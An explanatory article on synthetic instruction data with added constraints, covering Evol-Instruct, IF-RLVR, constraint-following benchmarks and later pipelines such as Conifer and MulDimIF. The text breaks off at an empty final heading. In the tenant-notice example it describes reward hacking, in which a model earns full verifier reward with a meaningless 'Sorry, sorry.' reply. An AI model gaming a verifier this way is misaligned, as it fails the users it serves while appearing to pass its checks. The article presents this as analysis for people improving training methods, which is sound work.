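# Synthetic instruction data with added constraints, and what it teaches language models to prioritise

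## What does it mean to add constraints to an instruction, and why do developers do it?

Synthetic instruction data with added constraints is training data for language models, made by having a program or another language model add explicit requirements to existing instructions. For example, "Summarise this article" becomes "Summarise this article in exactly three paragraphs and use the word *budget* twice". Developers produce this data because users include such requirements in their prompts and models often fail to meet them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers explain in their technical reports how they improve models' ability to follow these requirements, usually with synthetic data made for the purpose.

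### How a model learns from instructions

In pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This does not yet make it an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a list of dates. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through further training, known as post-training, for which Lambert describes three main methods.

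Supervised instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good answers. The model learns to reproduce those answers, including their faults.

Preference optimisation compares whole responses. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. In the classic form, they train a reward model to predict these judgements, then use reinforcement learning to make highly scored responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

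Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a verifier where the reward model was. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced it under that name for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The model writes a response y, the verifier checks it, and training makes passing responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

v(y) − β · KL(model, reference policy)

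where v(y) is a fixed amount if the response passes (10 in Tülu 3) and 0 if it fails. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of moving. Lambert and colleagues used the method on mathematics problems, where the verifier compares the final answer with the known one, and on instructions with constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues later gave the constrained case its own name, IF-RLVR.

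### Request and constraints

A constrained instruction consists of a request, x, which states the task, and one or more constraints, c1 to cn, which state conditions on the response. The line between them is partly a convention. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from "Recommend 5 films to me" and counts "Chinese" and "released before 1990" as constraints, although someone who typed the whole sentence might consider all of it the request. In synthetic data, the request is the seed instruction that came first, and the constraints are whatever the pipeline then added to it.

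*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints into two kinds by how they are checked. A short program can check a hard constraint, such as a word count, a format or a required keyword. A soft constraint, such as a formal style, needs the judgement of a person or a language model. "Hard" here means checkable by rule, not difficult to follow, though most models can keep a polite tone easily and have trouble with an exact word count.

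The boundary between instructions a program can check and those it can't is not entirely sharp. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody can state a clear standard for "write with a funny tone", but they also concede that very few instructions are fully checkable by program. For example, if a model is told to end an email with a given postscript and puts that postscript in bold, a simple character comparison will count this as a failure, though a reader wouldn't.

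### Why machines do the adding

Human-written instructions tend to be easy or moderately difficult, according to *WizardLM* (2023), the paper that introduced Evol-Instruct, a method of having a language model rewrite instructions into harder ones. The paper bases this on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. It says the reason is probably that few paid annotators are experts and that the mental effort of writing complex instructions tires people out long before they have written enough of them.

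Developers also add constraints to existing instructions because it costs less than paying people to write new ones. The Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instructions grew out of only 175 written by people, and four rounds of Evol-Instruct expanded it to 250,000. Lambert and colleagues used a simpler method for one of the Tülu 3 datasets. They combined randomly sampled existing instructions with constraints from a published list to produce 65,530 new prompts.

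Hard constraints are also attractive because checking them takes almost no time or money. Zhou and colleagues describe human evaluation as slow, expensive and difficult to reproduce, and say that the quality of evaluation by a language model depends on the model used. A program that counts words returns the same result every time. This matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, which requires scoring many responses. Pyatkin and colleagues drew 16 responses for each prompt and typically built sets of 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, so one pass over a set of 60,000 would produce 960,000 responses to score.

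Checking a word limit also requires no reference answer. Unlike a verifier for a mathematics problem, which needs the solution, a verifier for "under 40 words" works equally well on a poem, a recipe or a letter of complaint. Developers can therefore add checkable constraints to requests that have no single right answer and get a reward signal for tasks that otherwise offer none, although the signal measures only whether the response meets the constraint.

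### A notice to tenants

Suppose a landlord asks for a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday, and adds the constraints "under 40 words" and "use the word *sorry* at least twice". Both are hard constraints. The verifier counts the words and the uses of "sorry", and passes a response that meets both conditions.

| Response | Words | "Sorry" | Verifier | Informs the tenants? |
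|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, sorry." | 2 | 2 | Pass | No |
| "The water will be off on Tuesday. Sorry, sorry." | 9 | 2 | Pass | Yes |
| "We are sorry to tell you that the water will be off on Tuesday. Please fill a jug or two beforehand. Sorry for the trouble." | 25 | 2 | Pass | Yes |
| "The water will be off on Tuesday. Please fill a jug or two beforehand. Sorry for the trouble." | 18 | 1 | Fail | Yes |

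With an all-or-nothing reward like that of Tülu 3, "Sorry, sorry." earns 10 points, the same as the careful notice in the third row. The notice in the last row earns nothing, though any tenant would rather have it than the two-word apology. The KL penalty, which measures distance from the old model, offers some protection because an ordinary assistant seldom answers a request for a notice with two words. But it doesn't measure whether the response tells tenants about the water. A model that raised its score by writing "Sorry, sorry." would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

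The example also shows the difference between a literal and a purposive reading of an instruction. A literal reading requires a response to satisfy only the stated words, while a purposive reading interprets those words by what the user is trying to achieve. "Sorry, sorry." fails even a literal reading, because it meets the constraints but isn't the notice the user requested. The response in the second row satisfies every stated word, but it fails the purposive reading, because a landlord hoping to calm annoyed tenants would be unlikely to pin it up.

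Purposive reading might go beyond the third row too. Tenants will want to know the hours, which the landlord forgot to give, so a thoughtful response might leave a blank or ask the landlord for them, but it should not invent them. Reading for purpose also has limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, asks for an interpretation that is neither too literal nor too liberal. A user who wants a word for "happy" may well be glad of several, while one who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten.

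Purpose is difficult to measure, so researchers often use response quality as a stand-in. Pyatkin and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge to score how well each response answered the prompt with the constraints removed. "Sorry, sorry." would score badly on this test. But the score only partly measures purposive reading, because a constraint can itself be a clue to what the user wants. If the landlord means to send the notice as a text message, a 300-word version with headings and advice on plumbing is useless, yet a judge that hasn't seen the 40-word limit could give it the highest mark. A low score is therefore fair evidence that a response failed the user, but a high score is weaker evidence that it served them.

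### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on constraint-following comes from a handful of tests. Three of them recur and remain in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) evaluates its training method on all three.

IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, consists of 541 prompts. Each has one or more constraints drawn from 25 templates, which include word limits, keyword counts and a ban on commas. A short program checks each constraint, and a model's score is either the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint or the share of individual constraints it meets.

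FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues, contains 820 instructions. It makes them harder by adding constraints one at a time, from one to five, on aspects such as content, situation, style and format. Rules check the responses to closed-ended instructions, and an LLM judge checks whether the responses to open-ended ones meet each constraint.

Many developers now train on IFEval's own templates, so IFBench, by Pyatkin and colleagues, is meant to test whether a model can meet kinds of constraint it wasn't trained on. It applies 58 new checkable constraints to 300 prompts. One of them requires two declarative sentences for every question.

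IFEval and IFBench don't use the request in scoring. Both constraints in the tenant notice fit IFEval templates, so if it had been an IFEval prompt, "Sorry, sorry." would have received full marks. FollowBench's judge reads the request, but its task is to decide whether each constraint holds. A higher score on any of these tests therefore means that a model satisfies constraints better, which could have different causes.

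Training on this kind of data may teach a model a skill, change its priorities, or both. The skill might be keeping count of its words as it writes or fitting a required word naturally into a sentence, which would not make it worse at answering the request. If its priorities change, it will give up more of the request whenever the request and a constraint conflict. The outcome plausibly depends on the training method. In supervised tuning, the model imitates complete responses, so it also practises answering requests if those responses answer them. In IF-RLVR, when a verifier of the constraints is the only source of reward, only regularisation towards the reference policy discourages the model from neglecting the request.

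## How does Evol-Instruct make an instruction harder?

Evol-Instruct prompts a language model to rewrite each seed instruction. A model then responds to the rewritten instruction, and a few rules discard failed rewrites. The remaining instructions go through the same steps again, for as many rounds as the developers choose. *WizardLM* used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, for both the rewriting and the responses. Adding a constraint is one of the method's six kinds of rewriting, so only part of the resulting data trains a model on added constraints.

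### The six operations

Five of the operations, which the paper calls in-depth evolving, make an instruction more complex. With the add-constraints prompt, the model adds one more constraint or requirement. Deepening increases the depth and breadth of a question. Concretising replaces general concepts with more specific ones, such as "exercise" with "swimming". If a task takes only a little thought, another operation rewrites the instruction to explicitly request several steps of reasoning. The last of the five complicates the input by attaching data to the instruction, such as a table, code or a web page. In one worked example from its prompt, "Shell scp file" becomes a question from someone who has tried to copy a file from a server, including the failed command and the error message.

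The sixth operation, in-breadth evolving, widens the range of topics in the data and doesn't aim to make the instruction harder. The model uses the old instruction as inspiration for a new one in the same domain. The new instruction should be rarer but similar in length and difficulty.

The in-depth prompts tell the model to act as a "Prompt Rewriter" and make the instruction "a bit harder" for well-known AI systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new version must still be reasonable, and humans must be able to understand and respond to it. All the in-depth prompts except the one for complicating the input also limit the addition to 10 to 20 words. The *WizardLM* team wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the trained model generalise less well.

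"Harder" therefore means harder for a machine. The prompt doesn't mention who might give the instruction or why. The result must be reasonable, which should exclude nonsense, but a requirement can be reasonable even if no user would have it.

### One instruction through four rounds

The table shows "Give three tips for staying healthy", an instruction from the Alpaca dataset, over four rounds of rewriting. The rewritten versions are invented, but they follow the rules in Evol-Instruct's prompts.

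| Round | Operation drawn | Instruction after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | None | Give three tips for staying healthy. |
| 1 | Concretise | Give three tips for maintaining cardiovascular health to an office worker in their fifties who sits for nine hours a day. |
| 2 | Add constraints | The same, plus: "Each tip must take no more than ten minutes of the working day." |
| 3 | Add reasoning steps | The same, plus: "Explain step by step how each tip affects blood pressure, and rank the tips by effect." |
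| 4 | In-breadth | Devise a four-week plan to help a researcher returning from six months in Antarctica readjust to daylight, and explain how each week's changes affect sleep, mood and appetite. Compare the plan with one for a submariner, and say which of the two would recover faster and why. |

The ten-minute limit in round 2 happens to suit a busy office worker, but requiring each tip to start with a different letter would have met the prompt's requirements equally well. The limit is gone by round 4 because in-breadth evolving produces a new instruction, which need not keep the old one's constraints.

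The paper's example starts from "1+1=?". The instructions evolved from it include a question about when 1+1 does not equal 2, a word problem about an apple and a banana, and a table to fill in with the speed of light in air, water and glass. Another is "How to prove 1 + 1 = 2 in the Goldbach Conjecture?" Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so it offers no way to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. This question looks harder than the seed, but the demand for a reasonable result evidently didn't prevent it.

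### How much of the data has an added constraint?

In each round, the pipeline draws one of the six prompts at random with equal probability. The chance that a line of descent never draws the add-constraints prompt in four rounds is (5/6)^4, or about 48%. The chance that it draws the prompt at least once is therefore

1 − (5/6)^4 ≈ 52%

This figure applies only to instructions in the fourth round. The final dataset combines the seeds with the instructions from every round, and the earlier ones have had fewer chances to gain a constraint. The figures are 0% for the seeds and 17%, 31%, 42% and 52% for the four rounds in order. If each generation is the same size and every rewriting succeeds, the average is about 28%. If in-breadth evolving also wipes out earlier constraints, the average falls to about 24%.

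These figures count only constraints from the add-constraints operation. Other operations can also add conditions, as concretising did in the table when it restricted the advice to an office worker in their fifties. Still, Evol-Instruct data is at most partly constraint data, so a model that improves after training on it may have benefited from the harder reasoning or the wider range of topics instead. The add-constraints prompt also doesn't require constraints that a program could check, so many of them are soft constraints.

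### Writing the responses and filtering the failures

Once an instruction has been through a round, the pipeline sends it to gpt-3.5-turbo again, with nothing added, and stores the reply as the training response. It then treats the rewriting as a failure in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges the new instruction equal to the old one, meaning that both have the same constraints and requirements and the same depth and breadth.
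- The response contains "sorry" and is under 80 words long, which the team took as a sign that the model had struggled to answer.
- The response consists only of punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").
- The new instruction contains words copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

When an attempt fails, the old instruction returns to the pool unchanged and is tried again in the next round. The procedure took three requests to the model for each of 52,000 instructions in each of four rounds, or 624,000 in total.

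None of the rules checks whether the response meets the newly added constraint. If the new instruction sets a limit of 100 words and the response has 180, the pair passes all four rules. This is especially risky because the rewriting prompt is designed to make the task harder for ChatGPT, which then writes the answer that the trained model will imitate. The rules have a fair chance of catching an outright refusal, but a fluent answer that ignores the constraint will go into the training data. Supervised tuning on such pairs could teach a model to treat constraints as optional.

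The rule about "sorry" can even favour responses that break a constraint. Suppose the instruction is the landlord's notice to tenants, with a limit of 40 words and two uses of "sorry". The filter would reject every response that meets both constraints, because each one contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words. A response could pass only by leaving out "sorry" or by running to at least 80 words.

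The pipeline also has no step for checking why a user would want the constraint or whether it fits the rest of the request. But ChatGPT responded to each instruction as a whole, so the examples mostly show a model attempting the request.

### What the first experiments found

*WizardLM* has several versions, and their results differ. The preprint came out in April 2023 and was revised in June 2023 and May 2025, and a conference version appeared in 2024. In all of them, the team trained the main model on 70,000 instructions sampled at random from the full 250,000, to match the amount of data behind Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The preprint reports on a model trained from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, while the conference version reports on one trained from the 13-billion-parameter version.

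Human judges who evaluated WizardLM, the preprint's model, found the evolved data better than Vicuna's human-written instructions, both on a test set balanced for difficulty and on Vicuna's own test set. On the difficult part of the balanced set, they also preferred WizardLM's responses to ChatGPT's. According to the preprint's abstract, WizardLM still lagged behind ChatGPT in some respects. In an automatic evaluation, GPT-4 rated WizardLM at more than 90% of ChatGPT's capacity on 17 of 29 skills.

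The conference version's abstract claims only that the model outperformed Alpaca and Vicuna. Ten annotators ranked responses to 218 real user instructions without knowing which model wrote each one, and WizardLM did significantly better than both. It averaged 58.96 across nine automatic benchmarks, compared with 54.60 for Vicuna, 43.44 for Alpaca and 76.15 for ChatGPT.

The comparison with Alpaca is more informative than the one with Vicuna. The team expanded Alpaca's data to 70,000 instructions and replaced its responses with new ones from ChatGPT, so both models learned from the same amount of data, with responses written by the same model. The evolved instructions therefore probably caused the improvement. Vicuna learned from a different set of responses, so the difference in that comparison could more easily have other causes.

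The team also checked whether the instructions had become harder by having five human annotators rate their difficulty from 1 to 10. The Alpaca seeds averaged 3.15, and the four evolved generations averaged 5.51, 5.86, 6.49 and 6.82. More than half of the increase came in the first round. When the team trained a separate model on each generation, the average benchmark score rose with every round.

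Evol-Instruct also worked well on instructions that people had written. Replacing the Alpaca seeds with 70,000 user-shared ChatGPT conversations raised the average score from 58.96 to 61.87. But the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 37.15 to 31.46, which the team attributed to the lower share of mathematics in the conversations (4.3%, against 11.8% in Alpaca).

These results provide little evidence of how well the trained models satisfy constraints. The nine benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics and general conversation, and none measures how many stated constraints a response meets. The annotators judged relevance, knowledge, reasoning, calculation and accuracy. The team varied the seeds, the amount of data, the rewriting model, the base model and the number of rounds, but did not isolate the effect of the add-constraints operation. The experiment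 showed that harder synthetic instructions made better training data than easy ones, but it did not establish whether a model trained on them would follow a constraint such as a word limit.

### Letting a model design the rewriting

A practical drawback of Evol-Instruct is that people have to write new operations for each kind of task. For example, a demand for faster code makes a programming exercise harder but doesn't apply to a request for a poem. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model do this work. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, replaces the six prompts with a single four-step prompt. The model lists ways to make the instruction more complex, makes a plan from several of them, carries it out and reviews the result for anything unreasonable. The new prompt keeps the limit of 10 to 20 added words.

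A second model, the optimiser, then improves this prompt. It works on a sample of about 2,000 instructions and repeats the following cycle:

1. The rewriting model evolves a small batch of instructions over several rounds.
2. The optimiser examines the results and writes feedback, for instance that the complexity did not increase.
3. The optimiser revises the prompt in light of the feedback. It does this several times in parallel, which yields several candidate prompts.
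4. Each candidate rewrites a separate development set, D, and the one with the lowest failure rate goes forward to the next cycle.

The failure rate is

λ = (number of failed rewritings) / |D|

where |D| is the number of instructions in the development set. The cycle ends when λ stops falling or after a maximum number of steps. Rules decide what counts as a failure from the form of the response. If it contains "Thank you" and ends in a question mark, for example, the model has probably reacted to the instruction as a piece of text instead of carrying it out.

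Zeng and colleagues define the best prompt as the one that gives the best model after training. Their search uses the failure rate as a stand-in, presumably because training a model for every candidate prompt would take a lot of compute. A low failure rate means that the rewritings produced usable instructions and recognisable answers. Those answers can still miss a constraint, so automating the prompt design does not fix this problem in the original pipeline.

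With GPT-4 in both roles, the evolved data improved on the seed data in every area tested. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained 0.63 points on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, and 13.84 percentage points on GSM8K. The advantage over the hand-written operations was smaller. In a separate comparison, the four-step prompt, before any optimisation, raised MT-Bench from 6.31 to 6.60 and the pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from 61.0% to 62.2%. Optimising that prompt raised GSM8K from 62.7% to 64.4%. The tests of instruction-following, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, score each response as a whole instead of checking each constraint.

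### Smaller models as rewriters

Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, tested developers' common assumption that the strongest available model writes the best instructions. They gave the same seed instructions to a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion). In the main comparison, a separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote all the responses, so any difference should come from the instructions. They applied the operations in a fixed order instead of at random, and left out the one that complicates the input.

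They then trained six base models on each version of the data and tested them on IFEval, which measures constraint satisfaction. After one round, models trained on the smaller rewriter's instructions scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. By the strict measure, which requires a response to meet every constraint in the prompt, their advantage averaged about 2.4 percentage points for each pair of rewriters. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B trained on the Qwen2 data, which scored 34.75% with the small rewriter and 36.41% with the large one.

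The picture changed over further rounds. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with Qwen2.5-72B rating the difficulty of the evolved Alpaca instructions.

| Training data | Difficulty, 8B rewriter | IFEval, 8B rewriter | Difficulty, 70B rewriter | IFEval, 70B rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 66.35 | 35.49% | 52.89 | 33.83% |
| Round 2 | 77.62 | 36.78% | 68.16 | 32.53% |
| Round 3 | 82.44 | 33.09% | 75.73 | 35.12% |

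The seed instructions had a difficulty of 27.63, and a model trained on them scored 23.11%. Most of the improvement therefore came in the first round, whichever model did the rewriting. Part of the improvement may be due to the responses, because the model that answered the evolved instructions was much stronger than the one that answered the original Alpaca instructions.

Hui and colleagues attribute the drop in the third round to excessive difficulty. Nearly 70% of the small model's third-round Alpaca instructions were rated "very hard". This supports the concern that led the WizardLM team to cap the added words, although their own scores had kept rising through four rounds on different benchmarks. However, a score of about 35% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of roughly two points, so a drop of only two or three points between single training runs could be partly chance. The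 11 wins out of 12 are better evidence than any one row of the table.

Removing instructions made up for some of the loss. The researchers scored each pair of instruction Q and response A by

L(A|Q) / (L(Q) · L(A))

where L is the average loss, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. L(A|Q)/L(A) is an existing score for how much the instruction contributes to predicting the response, and dividing by L(Q) marks down instructions that are themselves hard to predict. Training on the top-scoring quarter of the third-round data gave 34.01%, slightly more than the 33.09% from all of it. Selecting a quarter by the existing score gave only 30.87%.

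The small model wrote better training instructions despite being weaker, apparently because its rewritings varied more. The researchers found that it assigned lower probability to its most likely next word, and they suggest that the large model follows the rewriting prompt too closely. When both had to add constraints to "Give three tips for staying healthy", the large model essentially added only that the tips should be practical. The small one added that the person has no time for exercise and cannot limit their diet. The original add-constraints prompt requests one more constraint, so the small model may have produced the harder instruction partly by adding two.

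Unlike a word limit, those two circumstances also describe a person whose needs a good answer would have to consider. But the small model invented that person, and the only reward for its rewritings came from the later benchmark scores.

### Evol-Instruct in 2026

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents Evol-Instruct as a way of generating training data, with in-depth and in-breadth operations, but it describes the filter differently from the original. For example, it includes a rule against instructions that are shorter than their seeds, which was not one of WizardLM's four filter rules. The guide is better evidence that people still teach the method than that developers still use it in its 2023 form to train models.

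*SEIF* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, includes a step that closely resembles the add-constraints operation. A model called the Instructor adds hard or soft constraints to seed instructions. A filter removes instructions that are invalid or contain conflicts, another model attempts the rest, and a judge calculates the share of constraints each response meets. The Instructor's reward is 1 minus that share. If a response meets three of four constraints, the Instructor receives 0.25 and the responding model receives 0.75.

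*SEIF* includes the compliance check that Evol-Instruct lacked, but still aims to make instructions harder for a machine. If an instruction passes the filter, the Instructor receives a higher reward when the other model misses more constraints, whether or not a user would ever have wanted them.

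## Where do the constraints come from in later pipelines?

Evol-Instruct lets a language model choose each new constraint freely and doesn't check whether a response can meet it. Later pipelines take their constraints from templates that people wrote in advance, from a language model that works through a series of smaller tasks, or from finished responses that already meet them. The source largely determines whether any response can satisfy the instruction, how much the data costs, and whether the constraint relates to the request.

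### Sampling from a fixed list

IFTrain is a set of 29 constraint templates that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training, each with a short program that checks whether a response meets the constraint. A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "In your response, the word {word} should appear {N} times". The templates cover skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. They are meant to be separate from those in IFBench, but the paper lists one template in both. That template requires a keyword to appear at a specified position in a specified sentence.

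The pipeline builds a training prompt in three steps:

1. It draws a request at random from the instruction data for Tülu 3.
2. It appends at least one and up to n templates, from IFTrain, IFEval's 25 templates or both. The experiments tried values of n from 1 to 6. A dictionary of conflicts keeps contradictory templates apart.
3. It fills in the blanks, using a wider range of values than IFEval does.

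If the request were the landlord's water notice, the result might be: "Write a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday. The word *physical* should appear 3 times. Enclose every word in your response within square brackets."

One of the actual prompts begins with a problem about a flower shop. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every yuan it took off the price. The request is to find the price cut that gives the highest profit. With a cut of x yuan, the daily profit is

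(40 − x)(20 + 25x)

which peaks at x = 19.6, with a profit of 10,404 yuan. The constraints require at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", at least six highlighted sections and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The solution takes a few lines, so most of the 972 words would have to be padding.

The program picks constraints without taking the request into account, so they have no connection to it. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem unnatural or contrived. A few of the templates override the request instead of setting a condition on the answer. In one, the model must repeat the request word for word and not answer it, and in another, it must copy the instruction instead of following it. A model that obeys these templates is still following the prompt literally.

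The dictionary of conflicts is a safeguard that takes little work to build, since the 54 templates form only 1,431 pairs, few enough for people to check. But if it only records pairs, it will miss contradictions that arise only when three templates are combined. For example, IFTrain has one template that requires two paragraphs, another that requires every sentence to start with a given word, and a third that forbids using any word twice. A response can meet any two of these constraints but not all three, because two paragraphs need at least two sentences, and the second would have to repeat the opening word.

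The dictionary also covers only conflicts between constraints, not conflicts between a constraint and the request. Another IFTrain template bans full stops "as punctuation and in general", which in the flower-shop problem would rule out the decimal point in 19.6. A model could write 98/5 instead, but other combinations of request and constraint may have no such workaround. Human annotators checked that the constraint suited the request in every IFBench test prompt, but Pyatkin and colleagues describe no such check for the far more numerous training prompts.

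In an experiment with preference data, five models responded to prompts with up to five constraints. The share of responses that met every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for Qwen 72B. Of these fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five. Most of the models failed on the same prompts, which could mean that those prompts were impossible or just very hard. For 31,751 prompts, at least one response met every constraint, so those prompts can be satisfied if the verifiers are right.

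This method takes little further work once people have written the templates and the checking programs. A prompt that is impossible to satisfy also does less harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised tuning, where the model would imitate a stored response that breaks the constraint.

Nvidia had used a similar method earlier. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the 2024 technical report on its Nemotron-4 340B model describes combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's taxonomy, so the requests were machine-made too.

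### Having a model write the constraints

A fixed list can't supply a constraint that depends on the request, such as telling the tenants where to collect drinking water. A language model can, but Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Conifer*, found that GPT-4 struggled to write instructions with several complex constraints in one go. They therefore divided the work into smaller tasks for GPT-4 Turbo, starting from 6,000 queries that ChatGPT users had shared online:

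1. **Reframing.** The model rewrites each query in at least three ways, without changing the main things it is about.
2. **First filter.** The model removes queries that lack the context needed for a meaningful answer.
3. **Constraint generation.** The model identifies the subjects and objects in the query and lists possible constraints, sorted into categories and specific items. For a query about names, "Cultural Background" could be a category and "Chinese" an item in it. The prompt includes examples written by people, because the model did not produce suitable constraints consistently without them.
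4. **Recombination.** The model selects suitable constraints from the list and works them into the query. It writes up to five versions, and each harder version brings in one or two categories and two or three items.
5. **Second filter.** The model looks for conflicts that the recombination may have caused.

This table shows how the landlord's request might go through these steps. The wording is invented.

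| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reframing | Draft a message to residents about Tuesday's interruption to the water supply. |
| Constraint list | Audience: families with babies, older residents. Practical advice: where to collect drinking water, how to flush a toilet with a bucket. |
| Level 1 | Draft a message about Tuesday's interruption to the water supply for families with babies and older residents. |
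| Level 2 | The same, plus: "Explain where to collect drinking water and how to flush a toilet with a bucket." |

These constraints are clearly relevant to the request, and a landlord might well welcome the advice about drinking water. But the model also added an audience that the landlord never mentioned. A model can generate a constraint that fits the topic without information about the user's goal.

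GPT-4 also tended to add constraints on content and had difficulty adding numerical and format constraints. So Sun and colleagues took 1,000 of the recombined instructions and had the model add a format or numerical constraint to each, using a set of 32. GPT-4 had expanded this set from three seed constraints, and the researchers had reviewed it by hand. Even this pipeline therefore relied on a fixed list for many of its hard constraints.

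GPT-4 then responded to the roughly 35,600 instructions. Sun and colleagues made the versions from each seed successive turns of one conversation, easiest first, to introduce the constraints gradually to the model being trained. The first level had 9,167 instructions and the fifth had 5,017, because not every conversation reached it.

Conifer also includes two smaller sets of examples. In the first, which has 977 examples, each response includes an explanation of how it meets its format and numerical constraints. In the second, which has 2,327 examples, all from the hardest level, GPT-4 identifies the constraints its own response missed and then writes a new response. These corrections show that GPT-4 did not reliably satisfy the hardest instructions it had helped to write. Sun and colleagues describe no step that removes non-compliant responses from the rest of the data, so Conifer only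 partly fixes this weakness of Evol-Instruct.

In *IOPO*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) included such a step when they built the TRACE dataset. Qwen2-72B expanded simple instructions into constrained ones and checked them for faults, such as constraints that merely repeated the task. It then wrote responses and rated how well they complied. Only responses rated 10 out of 10 went into the supervised tuning data. TRACE has 119,345 training instructions with an average of 4.36 constraints. A perfect rating is some evidence that a response can satisfy the instruction, but the model is judging its own work, and for something like a word count it is less reliable than a program.

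### What conflict checks catch and miss

Some of the instructions that Conifer's filters removed were clearly faulty, such as one that asked for the total payroll "if 75% is paid in checks" without giving any amounts. Other removals are harder to defend. One instruction asked about the specifications, antenna design and protocol features of a wireless module for a sensor network, and limited the answer to seven items. GPT-4 rejected it because a full answer would need more than seven. But an engineer could have named the seven most important items, and users often set a limit because they want someone to make that selection. A filter like this can remove useful constraints along with impossible ones.

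A newer pipeline checks for conflicts after every addition. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MulDimIF*, had GPT-4o carry out three steps, again starting from shared ChatGPT conversations:

1. **Expansion.** The pipeline randomly picks a category that the instruction doesn't yet have, from content, format, language and length. The model then adds one or two specific constraints from that category.
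2. **Conflict detection.** The model checks that the instruction states every constraint and that none of them contradict each other. If either check fails, the pipeline discards the instruction. Otherwise it returns to the first step, until all four categories are present.
3. **Rewriting.** The model turns the instruction into one of three patterns. The constraints appear in a numbered list, run through the text, or follow three solved examples with constraints of the same kind.

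The constraints are thus partly random and partly fitted to the question. A random draw decides the type of the next constraint, such as length or format, and the model only looks for a suitable one of that type. Conifer instead chooses from a list made for each query.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the steps with the question "What is the largest animal?" The answer must capitalise every word, include "largest" and end with a full stop. If it includes a table, the table must have at most three rows. The answer must also be 10 to 20 words long. A table would be out of place in so short an answer, but the constraints don't contradict each other because the table is optional. The instruction therefore passes the check, although the table constraint has almost no effect, since a model can satisfy it by not making a table.

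When the model spreads the constraints through the text, it often adds reasons for them. One instruction asks how to reverse engineer the video game Geometry Dash and requires the answer in JSON, a structured data format for computer programs, with at least three levels of nesting. The stated reason is that this ensures a detailed and comprehensive explanation, although a deeply nested object can be just as superficial as a flat one. Another instruction asks who the civil-rights campaigner Ida B. Wells was and requires a capital letter on every word to keep the style consistent. The model made up these reasons after a random draw had chosen the type of constraint. They look like a real user's purposes, but they give a model poor practice in working out what a user wants.

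Besides using GPT-4o for quality control, the researchers had six computer science students spend four weeks checking and correcting all 9,106 instructions and the programs that verify them. The students kept an instruction only if at least two of them agreed that it had no errors. This took 24 person-weeks. At the same rate, checking 60,000 prompts would take about 158 person-weeks, or roughly three years of work for one person.

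Even that review did not remove every odd request. One published example asks for "some conjugations" of the verb "to read" in Mandarin Chinese, in traditional characters and at most 150 words, but Mandarin verbs don't conjugate. Reviewers were told to check that the constraints were present, clear and free of conflict. The constraints here don't conflict, so the false assumption in the request could easily get through.

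The RAIF pipeline, described in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (UTU Team, 2025), draws checkable constraints from a pool of templates and tests in advance whether they are compatible. A language model adds constraints on style and meaning, each with a question for a judge, such as whether the answer has the tone of Confucius. The pipeline then removes responses that fail these checks. The team still found similar faults in its instructions, including unreasonable constraints and nonsensical requests, so it summarised seven typical faults and had language models check the instructions again.

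The team's example of a fault is an instruction to give a very short, concise answer in four sections. A response could satisfy this with four sections of one line each, and a verifier might well pass it. But someone who wants a very short answer is unlikely to want four sections. To reject this instruction, a filter has to test whether a sensible person would give it, not just whether a response can satisfy it.

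### Reading constraints off a finished response

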